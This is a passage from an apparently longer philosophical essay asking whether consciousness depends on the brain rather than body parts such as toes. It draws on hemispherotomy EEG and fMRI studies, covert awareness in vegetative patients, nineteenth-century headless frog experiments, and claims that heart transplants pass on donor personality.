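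Whenever a patient turns out to be conscious without some part of the brain, a defender of step (2) can say that the remaining parts were enough. One could object that this makes step (2) too easy to defend, but the reply leads to predictions. If a patient's one remaining hemisphere has taken over the functions of both, then damage to it should be much more serious than it would be for someone with two. A woman with no cerebellum should still fall into a coma if a stroke destroys the relevant part of her upper pons, whereas losing a toe should not put either patient in a coma.

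The cases do require a change to the argument, because "the brain" is too broad a term for what consciousness depends on. *Hemihydranencephaly*, which is about people born with only one hemisphere, concludes that one hemisphere connected to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher cognitive functions to develop. Kliemann and colleagues compared their six patients' scans with those of 1,482 healthy people, looking at networks of areas whose activity normally rises and falls together. In the patients' one hemisphere, areas within each network were as closely coordinated as usual, and areas in different networks were more closely coordinated than usual. Fisher and colleagues saw the same increase between networks in the Danish man. Nobody has shown that this increase helped the patients recover, but their networks had evidently survived the loss of half the cerebrum.

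Step (2) is therefore more plausible as a claim about particular organised systems, namely the upper brainstem and enough of the thalamus and cortex on at least one side. If Merker is right, a simple kind of consciousness may need even less. The toe and the cerebellum are both outside these systems, so the boundary that matters is not between the brain and the rest of the body.

A part that consciousness can do without may still contribute when it is there. Before the Danish man's stroke, for example, his right hemisphere may well have been part of his experience of seeing a face. So we can't exclude a missing hemisphere from consciousness just because a patient manages without it, and the same goes for a missing toe.

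## Whether tissue that cannot report could be conscious

Someone who has lost a toe can tell us that they still see, remember and feel as they did before. Reports like this are much of the evidence for step (2), the claim that consciousness depends on the brain and not on toes. But if the toe had experiences of its own that never reached the brain, the person would not have known about them before the operation and would not miss them afterwards. Their report therefore can't show whether the toe was conscious.

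A person who loses a toe might notice a difference if the toe had contributed to their experience, so their report is relevant evidence about that. But nothing they said could reveal an experience that belonged to the toe alone.

Studies of brain lesions have the same limit. When a stroke takes away a patient's experience of colour, researchers learn this because the patient says so or fails a test. Such studies bear directly only on the consciousness of the subject who reports, and leave open whether anything else in the same body is conscious. This limit matters because some people with brain injuries are conscious but can't show it.

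### Patients who respond only in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. They scanned her with functional MRI (fMRI), which estimates activity in each part of the brain from changes in blood flow. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house, each request activated the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers.

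According to the British Psychological Society, the neurologist Lionel Naccache raised two doubts at the time. The woman had relatively few lesions, so her case was a poor guide to most vegetative patients, whose brains usually have massive damage. He also asked why she didn't move if she was conscious and the parts of her brain that control movement were intact. Other critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have activated those areas automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest, much longer than one would expect from just hearing a word.

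Later studies strengthened the case. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that an apparently unresponsive man could answer simple questions about his family by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no". He answered five of the six correctly and gave no clear answer to the other. In 2015 Davinia Fernández-Espejo and colleagues offered a possible answer to Naccache's question. In a patient who could follow commands only in the scanner, they found damage to the fibres between the thalamus and the part of the cortex that controls movement.

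*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres, which used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded to them in at least one of these tests. However, 53 percent of those 60 already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Judging from the published percentages, about one in five of the patients whom doctors had diagnosed as comatose or vegetative (roughly 28 of 140) followed commands in the tests.

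The true proportion could be higher or lower, because the patients were not a random sample and the rate at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 percent. The tests also miss many people who are conscious. Among 112 patients who responded to commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38 percent) passed a scanner or EEG test. The tests require patients to keep up a mental task for minutes, which takes memory and concentration. A patient who cannot do this may still feel pain.

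These patients had brains, and the ones who passed could hear and understand an instruction, so the scanner in effect gave them a new way to report. It could not do this for a toe, which cannot understand a request to imagine tennis. The closest comparison we have for a toe is other living tissue that nobody can question.

### Islands of awareness

*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) defines an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that gets no sensory input from the world or the body and can't affect behaviour. The consciousness of a patient who follows commands in a scanner isn't an island, because the commands are sensory input.

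Some illnesses can almost cut the brain off from the body. In Guillain–Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In the worst cases, patients lose all movement, much of their sensation and the reflexes that doctors use to test the brainstem, so they can seem brain dead. Some patients who recovered remembered being vividly conscious, though in an altered state, while completely paralysed. We know about their experiences only because their nerves recovered and they could talk again.

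A brain isolated from its body could be conscious without being able to report it. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and pumped an artificial fluid through them. Many cells resumed their normal chemistry, and some neurons could still pass signals. The researchers saw no organised activity across the brain, but the fluid contained substances that suppress neural activity. Bayne and colleagues point out that if someone repeated the experiment without those substances and organised activity returned, we would have to ask whether the brain was conscious.

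A hemispherotomy leaves the disconnected half of the cerebrum alive but unable to affect what the patient says, so surgeons may have been creating islands of awareness for decades. People with Guillain–Barré syndrome can recover and describe what they experienced, but the disconnected half never regains its connections, so no later report can reveal whether it was conscious. It may not be completely cut off, since in some patients it still receives signals from the nose.

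A patient's report that nothing is going on in the isolated half would be no better evidence than the amputee's report about the toe. But the isolated half is a large piece of human cortex that once took part in a person's experience, and researchers can compare its activity with brain activity in people who can report their experiences.

### Slow waves in the isolated half

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, made this comparison in ten children. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Scalp electrodes recorded the children's waking brain activity up to a year before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. The researchers left out any stretches of recording that showed signs of epilepsy.

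An EEG signal is a mixture of slow and fast waves, and the slow ones normally have more power. If *P* is the power at frequency *f*, the relationship is roughly

*P* = *c* × *f*^β,

where *c* is a constant that reflects the overall strength of the signal. The number β is the spectral exponent. It is normally negative, and the more negative it is, the more the slow waves dominate. If β is −1, for example, waves at 10 cycles per second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. If β is −3, they have a thousandth. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relationship is a straight line, and β is its slope.

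The exponent is useful here because it depends on the balance between slow and fast waves, not on total power, which may fall simply because a diseased hemisphere has less cortex. It tends to be more negative in deep sleep, in the vegetative state and under many general anaesthetics. It seems to track more than whether a person is moving, because it stays closer to its waking value under the anaesthetic ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but dreaming vividly.

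After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly in the matching area on the other side. Colombo and colleagues then compared the children with 44 others who had no neurological problems and had fallen asleep during an EEG. The exponent on the connected side was similar to that of the comparison group when awake. On the isolated side, it fell between the group's values for N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), even though the children who had surgery were awake and some were watching cartoons.

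The connected side had also lost its links with the opposite hemisphere, but its activity did not slow in the same way, so the slow waves probably come from losing input from the brainstem and thalamus. Isolated pieces of cortex in animals produce similar waves. During a slow wave, many neurons briefly fall silent together, which interrupts the prolonged exchange of signals that, according to several theories, is necessary for consciousness.

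But the isolated half is not in ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were weaker and longer than those of healthy sleepers, and it had no sleep spindles, brief bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. The original disease may also have caused some of the slowing, since the exponent on the diseased side was already slightly low before surgery.

People in deep sleep aren't always unconscious. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people woken from N3, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, reported some experience about 30 percent of the time. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small patch of cortex with a waking pattern. For these reasons, Colombo and colleagues conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. In Scientific American's *Can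 a severed brain remain conscious?*, Marcello Massimini, who led the study, says that slow waves are a proxy for unconsciousness but "that's not watertight".

The isolated half might be unconscious because it gets no input from the brainstem and thalamus. Bayne and colleagues describe two possible reasons why this input would matter. The brainstem and thalamus might be background conditions that keep the cortex active, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation could in principle replace them and an isolated hemisphere could become conscious. Or their activity might be part of consciousness itself, in which case no hemisphere could be conscious without it. The slow waves are consistent with both possibilities.

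### Networks in the isolated half

Evidence from fMRI at first seems to point the other way. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Blood flow in their isolated hemispheres was low, but areas that normally work together still did so. A computer program that the researchers had trained to tell minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones gave the boys' healthy hemispheres a higher probability of being minimally conscious than their isolated ones. The comparison is crude because the program had no category for a fully conscious brain, though one of the boys was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

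Bauer and colleagues studied a larger group of 26 people who had undergone hemispherotomies and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked at the default-mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. They could examine the connected hemisphere in all 26 patients, but the isolated one in only eight, because disease or surgery had damaged too much of the network in the others. Their findings about isolated hemispheres therefore come from the best-preserved ones.

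In those eight, activity at the back of the network still rose and fell with activity at the front, much as it did in the volunteers. In healthy brains, activity in some areas outside the network tends to fall when activity inside it rises. This opposition was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres, as it is in many patients with disorders of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues suggest that if the isolated half is conscious at all, it may be less conscious than a normal waking brain.

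Two patients were scanned both before and after surgery. Before the operation, each had one default-mode network spread across both hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere had a separate version. In one patient, the network in the isolated hemisphere had lost its link to the front of the brain five months after surgery. The method also blurs signals slightly across the midline, so some of the apparent activity in the isolated hemisphere could have come from the other side.

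Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. On that view, they have shown that isolated hemispheres meet one requirement and may fail others. Colombo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the default-mode network is even this informative about consciousness, because it can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences.

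The two methods can give such different impressions because they measure different things. Bauer and colleagues measured changes in blood flow with cycles of about 12 to 110 seconds. These show which areas are active together, which depends largely on the fibres between them, and many of those fibres remain intact within an isolated hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues measured electrical waves lasting between a twentieth of a second and two seconds, which change a great deal when the cortex loses its input from the brainstem and thalamus. A hemisphere can therefore keep its networks while its neurons go through slow cycles like those of deep sleep. The groups also studied different patients, so we don't know how closely the two patterns coincide in any one brain.

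Disturbing the isolated half and seeing how it responds would be more informative. Researchers can apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and use EEG to measure the complexity of the response, a score called the perturbational complexity index. The score tends to be high in people who are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep. Both groups recommend this kind of test, but a pulse could set off seizures in tissue already prone to them.

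For now, the electrical evidence makes it more likely than not that isolated hemispheres have little or no experience, and the fMRI evidence does not outweigh it.

### The headless frog

An isolated hemisphere is brain tissue that produces no behaviour. Nineteenth-century physiologists argued about the opposite case, an animal with no brain that behaved as if it had a purpose.

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the most famous one as later textbooks presented it. The experimenter hangs up the frog, touches its thigh with paper dipped in acid, and notes which foot it uses to wipe the acid away. After washing the frog and waiting five minutes, the experimenter cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes its thigh with another foot or rubs it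 against a nearby surface.

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord, as well as the brain, produces consciousness. The frog seemed to have chosen a new way to reach the same goal, and we normally treat such choices as a sign of a mind. He drew the same conclusion about mammals and said that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls.

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while the brain was still there, and was now repeating them mechanically. But headless frogs can also cope with situations they are very unlikely to have met before. In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley reported that if someone holds the irritated leg out at a right angle to the body, the frog slowly raises its other leg into the same position until it can rub off the acid.

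This is a problem for Lotze's explanation, but not for every mechanical one. A mechanism can respond correctly to something new, as kitchen scales do when they weigh an object for the first time. A spinal cord might similarly use signals about the position of one leg to guide the other through a movement it has never practised. Spinal cords can also learn. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues reported that rats with severed spinal cords learned to keep a hind leg raised when lowering it brought a shock. This could be evidence either that the cord has a mind of its own or that simple learning doesn't require a mind.

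Physiologists did settle many of the facts. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres can hop round an obstacle towards the light, but it still has most of the rest of its brain. A frog left with only the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, can turn over when placed on its back. Without the medulla it can't turn over, but in 1871 William Rutherford found that it would still switch feet to wipe off acid.

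Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, thought he had evidence against a conscious spinal cord. He put a brainless frog and a blinded but otherwise intact frog in water and slowly heated it. The intact frog became agitated and tried to escape, while the brainless one sat still until the heat killed it. This suggests that the brainless frog didn't feel the heat as an intact frog would. But it might have lost the sense of heat and kept other sensations, just as a person can lose the sense of temperature without losing touch.

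### Why experiments did not settle the dispute

Huxley argued from human patients. If a man has a serious injury in the middle of his spinal cord, pinching his foot can make his leg jerk up violently, but he says he feels nothing. Huxley thought it safe to assume that a frog's cord is no more conscious than a man's.

The philosopher George Henry Lewes, Pflüger's main ally in Britain, was not convinced. The man's report shows that the pinch does not reach the consciousness connected with his mouth. If the lower part of his cord had a separate consciousness, he would say the same thing. This is the same objection as the one about the toe, except that the lower cord can at least pull a foot away from a pin.

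Lewes also argued that even if damage to the brain ends consciousness, it does not follow that the brain is the only organ of consciousness. Destroying the medulla stops an animal breathing, but nobody concludes that breathing happens in the medulla and not in the lungs.

Lewes's strongest argument was that if any kind of behaviour is good evidence of sensation and will, a headless frog should show it too, and he was confident he could find it there. If no behaviour is good evidence, we have no reason to think that intact frogs or other people have sensations. He illustrated this with a frog whose cord he had cut halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, it crawled and dragged the hind legs. When he irritated the back half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. He reasoned that if the stillness of the hind legs proved that they had no will, the stillness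 of the front legs should prove that they had none either.

One response is that behaviour is evidence of consciousness only alongside other facts, such as having a brain like ours. We could then accept other people's behaviour as evidence without accepting the headless frog's. But this assumes that the brain matters more for consciousness than the spinal cord does, which Pflüger and Lewes denied.

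In 1874 Huxley went further. He accepted that the headless frog acts with a purpose, but argued that consciousness never causes behaviour, even in a healthy human. He compared it to a steam locomotive's whistle, which accompanies the engine's work but does not contribute to it. If so, purposeful movement would be poor evidence of consciousness in any animal. Huxley admitted that no one could logically refute the belief that the spinal cord is conscious, but he thought we should treat anything that never shows itself as if it did not exist.

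William James (1890) saw that each side could extend its argument indefinitely. One could reason up from a mechanical spinal cord to a brain that was just a more complicated machine, or down from a conscious brain to a conscious cord. According to Klein, physiologists eventually sided with Huxley because looking for mechanical reflexes led to a great deal of successful research, not because any experiment settled the question. In a 1911 textbook, Walter Cannon told students that purposeful movements need not be intended, and gave an explanation close to Lotze's.

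Klein suggests that the rival positions were choices about how to do research, and so neither true nor false. That seems too strong, because if a headless frog's spinal cord feels pain when acid touches the skin, something bad is happening to it, whatever method physiologists find productive. There may be a fact about whether the cord feels pain that their experiments could not reveal.

The dispute is also relevant to the case of T.K., the boy whose body, including his spinal cord, lived for two decades after meningitis destroyed his brain. Anyone who agrees with Pflüger would have to take seriously the possibility that the cord was conscious.

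### What would count as evidence in a toe

A toe doesn't meet even Pflüger's standard. Huxley began with a frog's severed leg, which stays still when someone pinches the foot, cuts it, or touches it with a red-hot wire. If the leg is still attached to its own segment of spinal cord, it pulls away. So the behaviour that persuaded Pflüger and Lewes requires the cord, and neither a toe nor a whole leg can produce it alone.

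Anatomy may explain this, because a toe's sensory neurons pass their signals to other neurons only in the spinal cord and brainstem. Signals from two parts of the toe therefore generally have to leave it before they can combine. One exception is that when something irritates the skin, an impulse in one branch of a pain fibre can travel back down another branch and release chemicals that redden the surrounding area. This response happens within the toe, but it is very simple.

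An octopus arm is a better candidate for consciousness than a human toe. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms, and a severed arm can still pull away from something harmful. We would have some reason to wonder whether a toe felt anything if it contained that many connected neurons, kept up varied activity after a surgeon cut its nerves, and learned to avoid injury, but toes have none of these features. The human gut is also a better candidate than the toe, because it has hundreds of millions of neurons and can move food along without signals from the brain, though coordinating muscles does not require conscious experience.

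The main scientific theories of consciousness also suggest that toes are unlikely to be conscious. The table sets out what each theory implies, based on Bayne and colleagues' account of isolated brains, which it extends to a toe.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | Isolated hemisphere | A toe by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theories | A system that represents its own mental states | Conscious only if it still forms these representations | Not conscious |
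| Global workspace theory | Information that spreads widely through the brain, so that many processes can use it | Conscious only if activity can still spread this way | Not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Parts that affect one another so strongly that the whole does more than the parts would separately | Conscious to some degree, depending on how integrated it is | Almost certainly not conscious as a whole |
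| Externalist theories | A brain interacting with a body and its surroundings | Not conscious | Not conscious, though it may be part of a person's experience |

Integrated information theory is the most permissive of these. Under this theory, even a very simple system can have a trace of consciousness if its Φ (phi), a measure of integration, is above zero, but when two systems overlap, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A toe's parts are only loosely connected, so if anything in it were conscious, it would probably be single cells rather than the whole toe.

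Most of these theories imply that the toe is not conscious, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Researchers developed several of them largely by comparing what happens in the brain when people report an experience with what happens when they don't. A theory developed this way may describe only the kind of consciousness that people can report. Bayne and colleagues raise a similar worry about clusters of human brain cells grown in the laboratory, whose experiences, if they had any, might involve very different activity from ours.

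### Panpsychism and body parts

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of nature and exists in some form in the smallest physical things. Panpsychists usually think that particles such as electrons have extremely simple experiences. It doesn't follow that everything made of particles has an experience of its own, so a panpsychist can deny that toes are conscious. Similarly, a football crowd consists of conscious people, but few of us think the crowd is an additional conscious being.

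James illustrated the difficulty by imagining twelve men who are each told one word of a sentence and think of it as hard as they can. However closely they stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Panpsychists therefore need to explain how simple experiences combine into one like ours, which philosophers call the combination problem. Many look for the answer in how the brain is organised, and the toe is not organised that way.

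Panpsychism also gives no special status to toes. A toe is made of the same kinds of particles as a shoe, so if the particles in one have experiences, so do the particles in the other. The toe's particles would keep their experiences after an amputation, as would the particles in a damaged brain after a stroke. A panpsychist must still explain why the stroke changes what the person experiences and the amputation mostly doesn't, but can give much the same explanation as anyone else.

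Some earlier writers connected the body's parts more closely with the mind. Huxley quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish physician Robert Whytt, who suggested that the soul might remain in muscles cut from the body and cause them to contract. We can now explain those contractions by electrical and chemical changes in the muscle cells, so they are no longer a reason to believe a soul is there.

### Possible and probable

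Nobody has shown that toes have no experience of their own, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But this doesn't make it likely that they do. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, makes the difference clear. To find the new odds of a hypothesis, we multiply the old odds by

P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

An amputee would report no loss of consciousness whether or not the lost toe had a private experience. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the report is not evidence for or against such an experience. The same reasoning applies to a private experience in a kidney, a fingernail or a shoe.

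We therefore have to estimate the odds of consciousness from other evidence. They start fairly high for an unresponsive patient, who has a human brain and was conscious before the injury. Huxley's rule of ignoring whatever never shows itself would have led doctors badly wrong about some of these patients, who were following instructions before anyone had a scanner to detect it. The odds also start out substantial for an isolated hemisphere, though its slow waves lower them. They are almost zero for a toe, because it lacks the connections and activity that go with consciousness wherever we can check, and nothing it does would be easier to explain if it had feelings.

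Step (2) is easiest to defend as a claim about only the consciousness of the person who reports, which depends on the brain and not on toes. That a toe has no experience of its own is a separate claim. It is very probably true, but the evidence for it comes from the properties of toes rather than from what amputees say. Step (5) does not need this claim, because it concerns where the person goes, and an experience that belonged only to a toe would not be the person's.

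## Replacing organs and transplanting brain tissue

A lesion can show that a person needs a certain piece of tissue to see colours or stay awake. A transplant can test whether a trait moves with the tissue. If a donor and a recipient differ in some trait, and the recipient becomes like the donor after the operation, something in the transplanted tissue probably accounts for the difference. If the recipient doesn't change, the difference probably depends on something that wasn't transplanted.

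A trait can move with transplanted tissue without being located in it, just as moving a red shade to another lamp turns that lamp's light red. A transplant is therefore better evidence about what controls a trait than about where an experience is.

If step (1) of the argument about brains and toes is right, people with new hearts should keep their own personalities, and animals with new brain tissue may take on some of the donor's traits. *Post-Heart Transplant Changes and Perceived Donor-Recipient Correspondences* (Nigrelli, Lo Monaco and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 112,000 heart transplants between 1992 and 2024, so there are many recipients to ask.

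### Personality changes after a transplant

In research that Princeton University describes, people thought that a heart transplant or blood transfusion could make the recipient more like the donor. Laskowski, Halbeisen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 407 heart recipients in Germany about their donors and their beliefs about the heart. More than half said that the soul does not exist, but about as many said that the heart is the seat of the soul, so some apparently agreed with both statements.

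In 1992 Brigitta Bunzel and colleagues published interviews with 47 people who had received heart transplants in Vienna. According to Discover Magazine's *Can Getting a Heart Transplant Change Your Personality?*, 79 percent said their personality had not changed at all. Another 15 percent said it had changed because their lives had been in danger, not because of the donor's heart. The remaining three patients (6 percent) thought the new heart had changed them. A 45-year-old man with the heart of a 17-year-old boy said he now loved playing loud music through earphones and dreamed of a good stereo and a different car.

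Bunzel and colleagues thought that the 79 percent showed signs of denial, because they tended to change the subject or ridicule the question. But people also ridicule a question when they think it is silly. If ridicule counts as denial, it is hard to see how patients who had not changed could have shown that they hadn't.

Carter, Khoshnaw and colleagues (2024) report a much higher rate in *Personality Changes Associated with Organ Transplants*. Of the 47 American transplant recipients who completed their online survey, 42 (89 percent) reported at least one personality change. The rate was 91 percent among the 23 heart recipients and 88 percent among the 24 recipients of other organs, such as kidneys, livers and lungs. If the heart had a special connection with personality, we would expect a bigger difference. Heart recipients were more likely to report four or more changes (11 of 23, compared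 with 6 of 24), but in groups this small the gap could easily be due to chance.

The 89 percent figure is almost certainly too high for transplant recipients in general. Carter and colleagues recruited most participants through Facebook support groups and told them the survey was about personality changes, so people who had noticed a change had more reason to take part. The survey also counted new tastes in food, films or sport as personality changes, though many people's tastes change over the years without surgery. It had no comparison group of people who had been just as ill but kept their own organs.

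Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *My heart will go on*, Wahlers, Laskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed further answers from the same German survey. They found that 24 percent agreed with the statement that the heart had changed their personality, while 39 percent disagreed with the statement that it had had no influence on their personality.

| Study | Who answered | Heart recipients who reported a change |
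|---|---|---|
| Bunzel and colleagues | 47 patients in Vienna | 21 percent, including the 6 percent who thought the new heart was the cause |
| Wahlers and colleagues | About 390 patients of one German heart centre | 24 or 39 percent thought the new heart had changed them, depending on the wording |
| Carter and colleagues | 23 people, mostly from Facebook groups | 91 percent, whatever the cause |

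Some of these people probably did change, and there are ordinary explanations. Recipients take drugs to stop the immune system from attacking the new organ. One of these, tacrolimus, can make people irritable, and steroids can make them agitated. Drugs and months of hospital meals can also alter their sense of taste. A patient whose old heart could barely pump has more energy and a better blood supply to the brain after the transplant, and signals from the heart may affect anxiety. Someone who has spent a year expecting to die may care about different things afterwards. Several of these explanations apply equally to people with new livers or kidneys, which would explain why they reported about as many changes.

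### Resemblance to the donor

A change of personality is weak evidence that anything has come from the donor. A change that made recipients resemble their own donors would be much better evidence. *Changes in Heart Transplant Recipients That Parallel the Personalities of Their Donors* (Pearsall, Schwartz and Russek, 2002; first published in 2000) describes ten recipients who each seemed to match their donor in two to five ways.

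One recipient, a professor, had dreams in which a light flashed in his face and his face burned. His donor was a police officer who had died after being shot in the face. Another recipient, a white foundry worker, came to love classical music after receiving the heart of a black teenager who had died in a drive-by shooting on his way to a violin class. The foundry worker assumed that his donor would not have liked classical music, so a wish to resemble the donor can't easily explain his new taste.

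However, these ten people were not a random sample. Pearsall had heard of more than 74 transplant cases over ten years, 23 of them involving hearts, and Schwartz and Russek selected the ten after reading the interview transcripts. The researchers call the ten cases representative, but also describe the recipients as open to sharing such experiences. They accept that they can't tell how common such matches are.

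They also say that each recipient changed before any contact with the donor's family. But several recipients told their stories only after meeting the family or learning how the donor had died. One young woman had already seen photographs of her donor and heard his songs when she said she would have recognised him anywhere. A nine-year-old boy became terrified of water after receiving the heart of a girl who had drowned. He said he didn't know who his donor was, but he may have picked up something from his mother, who knew how the girl had died.

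Any two people will have some things in common. Claire Sylvia, an American dancer who received a heart and lungs in 1988, began to crave chicken nuggets and later learned that her donor, a young man, had been carrying some in his jacket when he died. Many young men like chicken nuggets, so the match could be a coincidence.

To see how easily matches can arise, suppose an interviewer compares a recipient with a donor in 30 respects, such as food, music, dreams and fears, and each has a one in ten chance of seeming to match. The expected number of matches is 30 × 0.1 = 3, and the chance of at least two is

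1 − 0.9³⁰ − (30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹) ≈ 0.82.

These numbers are made up, and some of the published matches are much more specific than a taste for spicy food. But Pearsall and colleagues don't report how many of their comparisons failed, so we can't tell whether two to five matches is more than we should expect by chance. In the 2000 article they called drugs, stress and coincidence "likely insufficient" to explain the matches, but they dropped "likely" in the 2002 version.

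Hou (2024), in *Biopsychosocial Effects of Donor Traits on Heart Transplant Recipients*, did a more systematic study in Taiwan by interviewing 13 recipients and their donors' families. The researchers judged that five of the recipients resembled their donors in two or more ways, but they knew which donor belonged to which recipient, and some of their standards were generous. For example, Hou counted a similarity in diet for a man who said his appetite had shrunk to about a third of what it was. His donor's widow said her husband had a healthy appetite and ate about as much as other men his age, though slowly.

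Hou also used a standard personality questionnaire. Recipients rated their current personality and their personality as they remembered it before the operation, and the donors' families rated the donors. The recipients' scores did not change significantly, and their new scores did not correlate significantly with the donors'. With only 12 usable pairs, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the results don't support the idea that personality transfers with the heart.

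A fairer test would be to give the 13 descriptions of recipients and the 13 descriptions of donors to judges who don't know who received whose heart, and ask them to match each recipient with a donor. Judges who were only guessing would get one pair right on average. If they regularly got six or seven right, and nobody had told the recipients about their donors, the result would need an explanation.

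German recipients come closer to meeting the second condition, because German law keeps donors' identities secret. Of the 117 people who told Wahlers and colleagues how they thought their donor had died, 79 percent said in an accident. Head injuries account for only about 15 percent of organ donors' deaths in Germany, and strokes and other bleeding in the brain are much more common. The comparison is rough, because some of the patients had received their hearts decades earlier, when the proportions may have been different, and nobody checked the guesses against the actual donors. Still, the recipients seem to have been imagining a typical donor rather than remembering their own.

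Nigrelli and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on the subject and similarly concluded that recipients' experiences are real and matter to their care, but that there is no good evidence that a heart transfers the donor's memories, personality or identity. Only seven of the articles reported new data on patients, and only two of those, by Pearsall and colleagues and by Hou, included independent information about the donors. Nigrelli and colleagues recommend studying recipients before the operation and again afterwards, before anyone tells them about the donor. Carter and colleagues suggest studying people who receive a kidney or part of a liver from a living donor, because researchers could then give both the donor and the recipient personality tests before and after surgery.

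### The cellular memory hypothesis

Some writers explain the reported matches by cellular memory, the idea that cells outside the brain store information about a donor's life and pass it on to the recipient. They suggest that the information could be in DNA, RNA (a related molecule that cells use to make proteins), the heart's own network of neurons, or the heart's electromagnetic field. *The Role of Cells in Encoding and Storing Information*, a 2024 review that is sympathetic to the idea, says that doctors dismiss such reports at once, which discourages patients from describing their experiences. That may well happen, and it would make the experiences seem rarer than they are, but it wouldn't explain what causes them.

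The donor's love of classical music presumably depended on patterns of connections in his brain. For the foundry worker to get it from him, those patterns would have had to leave a corresponding record in the cells of the donor's heart. After the transplant, the heart would have had to send that record to the foundry worker's brain and alter the right connections among billions of neurons that were never arranged like the donor's. Researchers have found that cells can send each other RNA in tiny packages and that the heart and brain exchange signals, but as Nigrelli and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that either process can carry a preference or a memory.

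Transplanted organs do sometimes transfer a food allergy. In 1997 Christophe Legendre and colleagues described a man who received a liver and a kidney from a donor who had died of a peanut allergy. Three months later the recipient, who had never been allergic to peanuts, ate some and developed a rash. Immune cells that came with the liver probably caused it. Their response to peanuts is a kind of memory, but the recipient didn't remember eating the donor's last meal. Doctors could also test for the allergy and explain it by known processes. No one has done either for the claim that a transplant can pass on a taste for classical music.

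### Artificial hearts and pig hearts

An artificial heart has no donor. In 1982 surgeons in Utah replaced the failing heart of Barney Clark, a retired dentist, with a mechanical pump. His wife is said to have asked beforehand whether he would still be able to love her. He lived for 112 days, with seizures and periods of confusion, but he could recognise his family and talk to them. Stan Larkin, a young man from Michigan, lived for 555 days with an artificial heart, carrying its power supply in a backpack and playing basketball, before he received a donor heart in 2016.

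Clark's and Larkin's devices still pumped in beats. In 2011 surgeons in Texas gave Craig Lewis, who was dying of heart disease, a pair of pumps that moved his blood in a steady stream. He had no pulse, but he woke up and spoke to his family. So a person can be conscious without a heartbeat, as long as something keeps the blood moving. These operations don't always remove every neuron in the heart, because surgeons often leave parts of its upper chambers in place. But if the heart held a large share of someone's personality, we would expect a much greater change when a machine replaced most of it.

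In January 2022 David Bennett, a 57-year-old American, became the first person to receive a heart from a genetically modified pig. He lived for two months and could talk to his family and doctors. Nobody reported that he had taken on any of the pig's traits, though he was too ill for anyone to notice a subtle change. His case still makes it hard to believe that a conscious human mind needs a human heart.

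### A hamster with another hamster's clock

Experiments that transplanted brain tissue in animals provide much better evidence of a trait moving with the tissue. Mammals have a daily clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN), a tiny cluster of neurons just above where the optic nerves cross. A hamster in constant darkness still wakes and runs in its wheel about once every 24 hours. Some hamsters have a mutation that shortens this cycle to about 20 hours, according to *Clocks for all seasons*.

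Ralph, Foster and colleagues (1990), in *Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period*, used this difference to test what the SCN does. Macmillan's *The Brain Clock Can Be Transplanted* sets out the steps for one hamster:

1. The researchers measured the rhythm of a normal hamster, which had a cycle of 24.5 hours.
2. They destroyed its SCN, and its daily rhythm disappeared.
3. They took SCN tissue from the fetus of a mutant hamster with a 19-hour cycle and put it where the hamster's own SCN had been.
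4. The rhythm came back, with the donor's cycle and not the hamster's original one.

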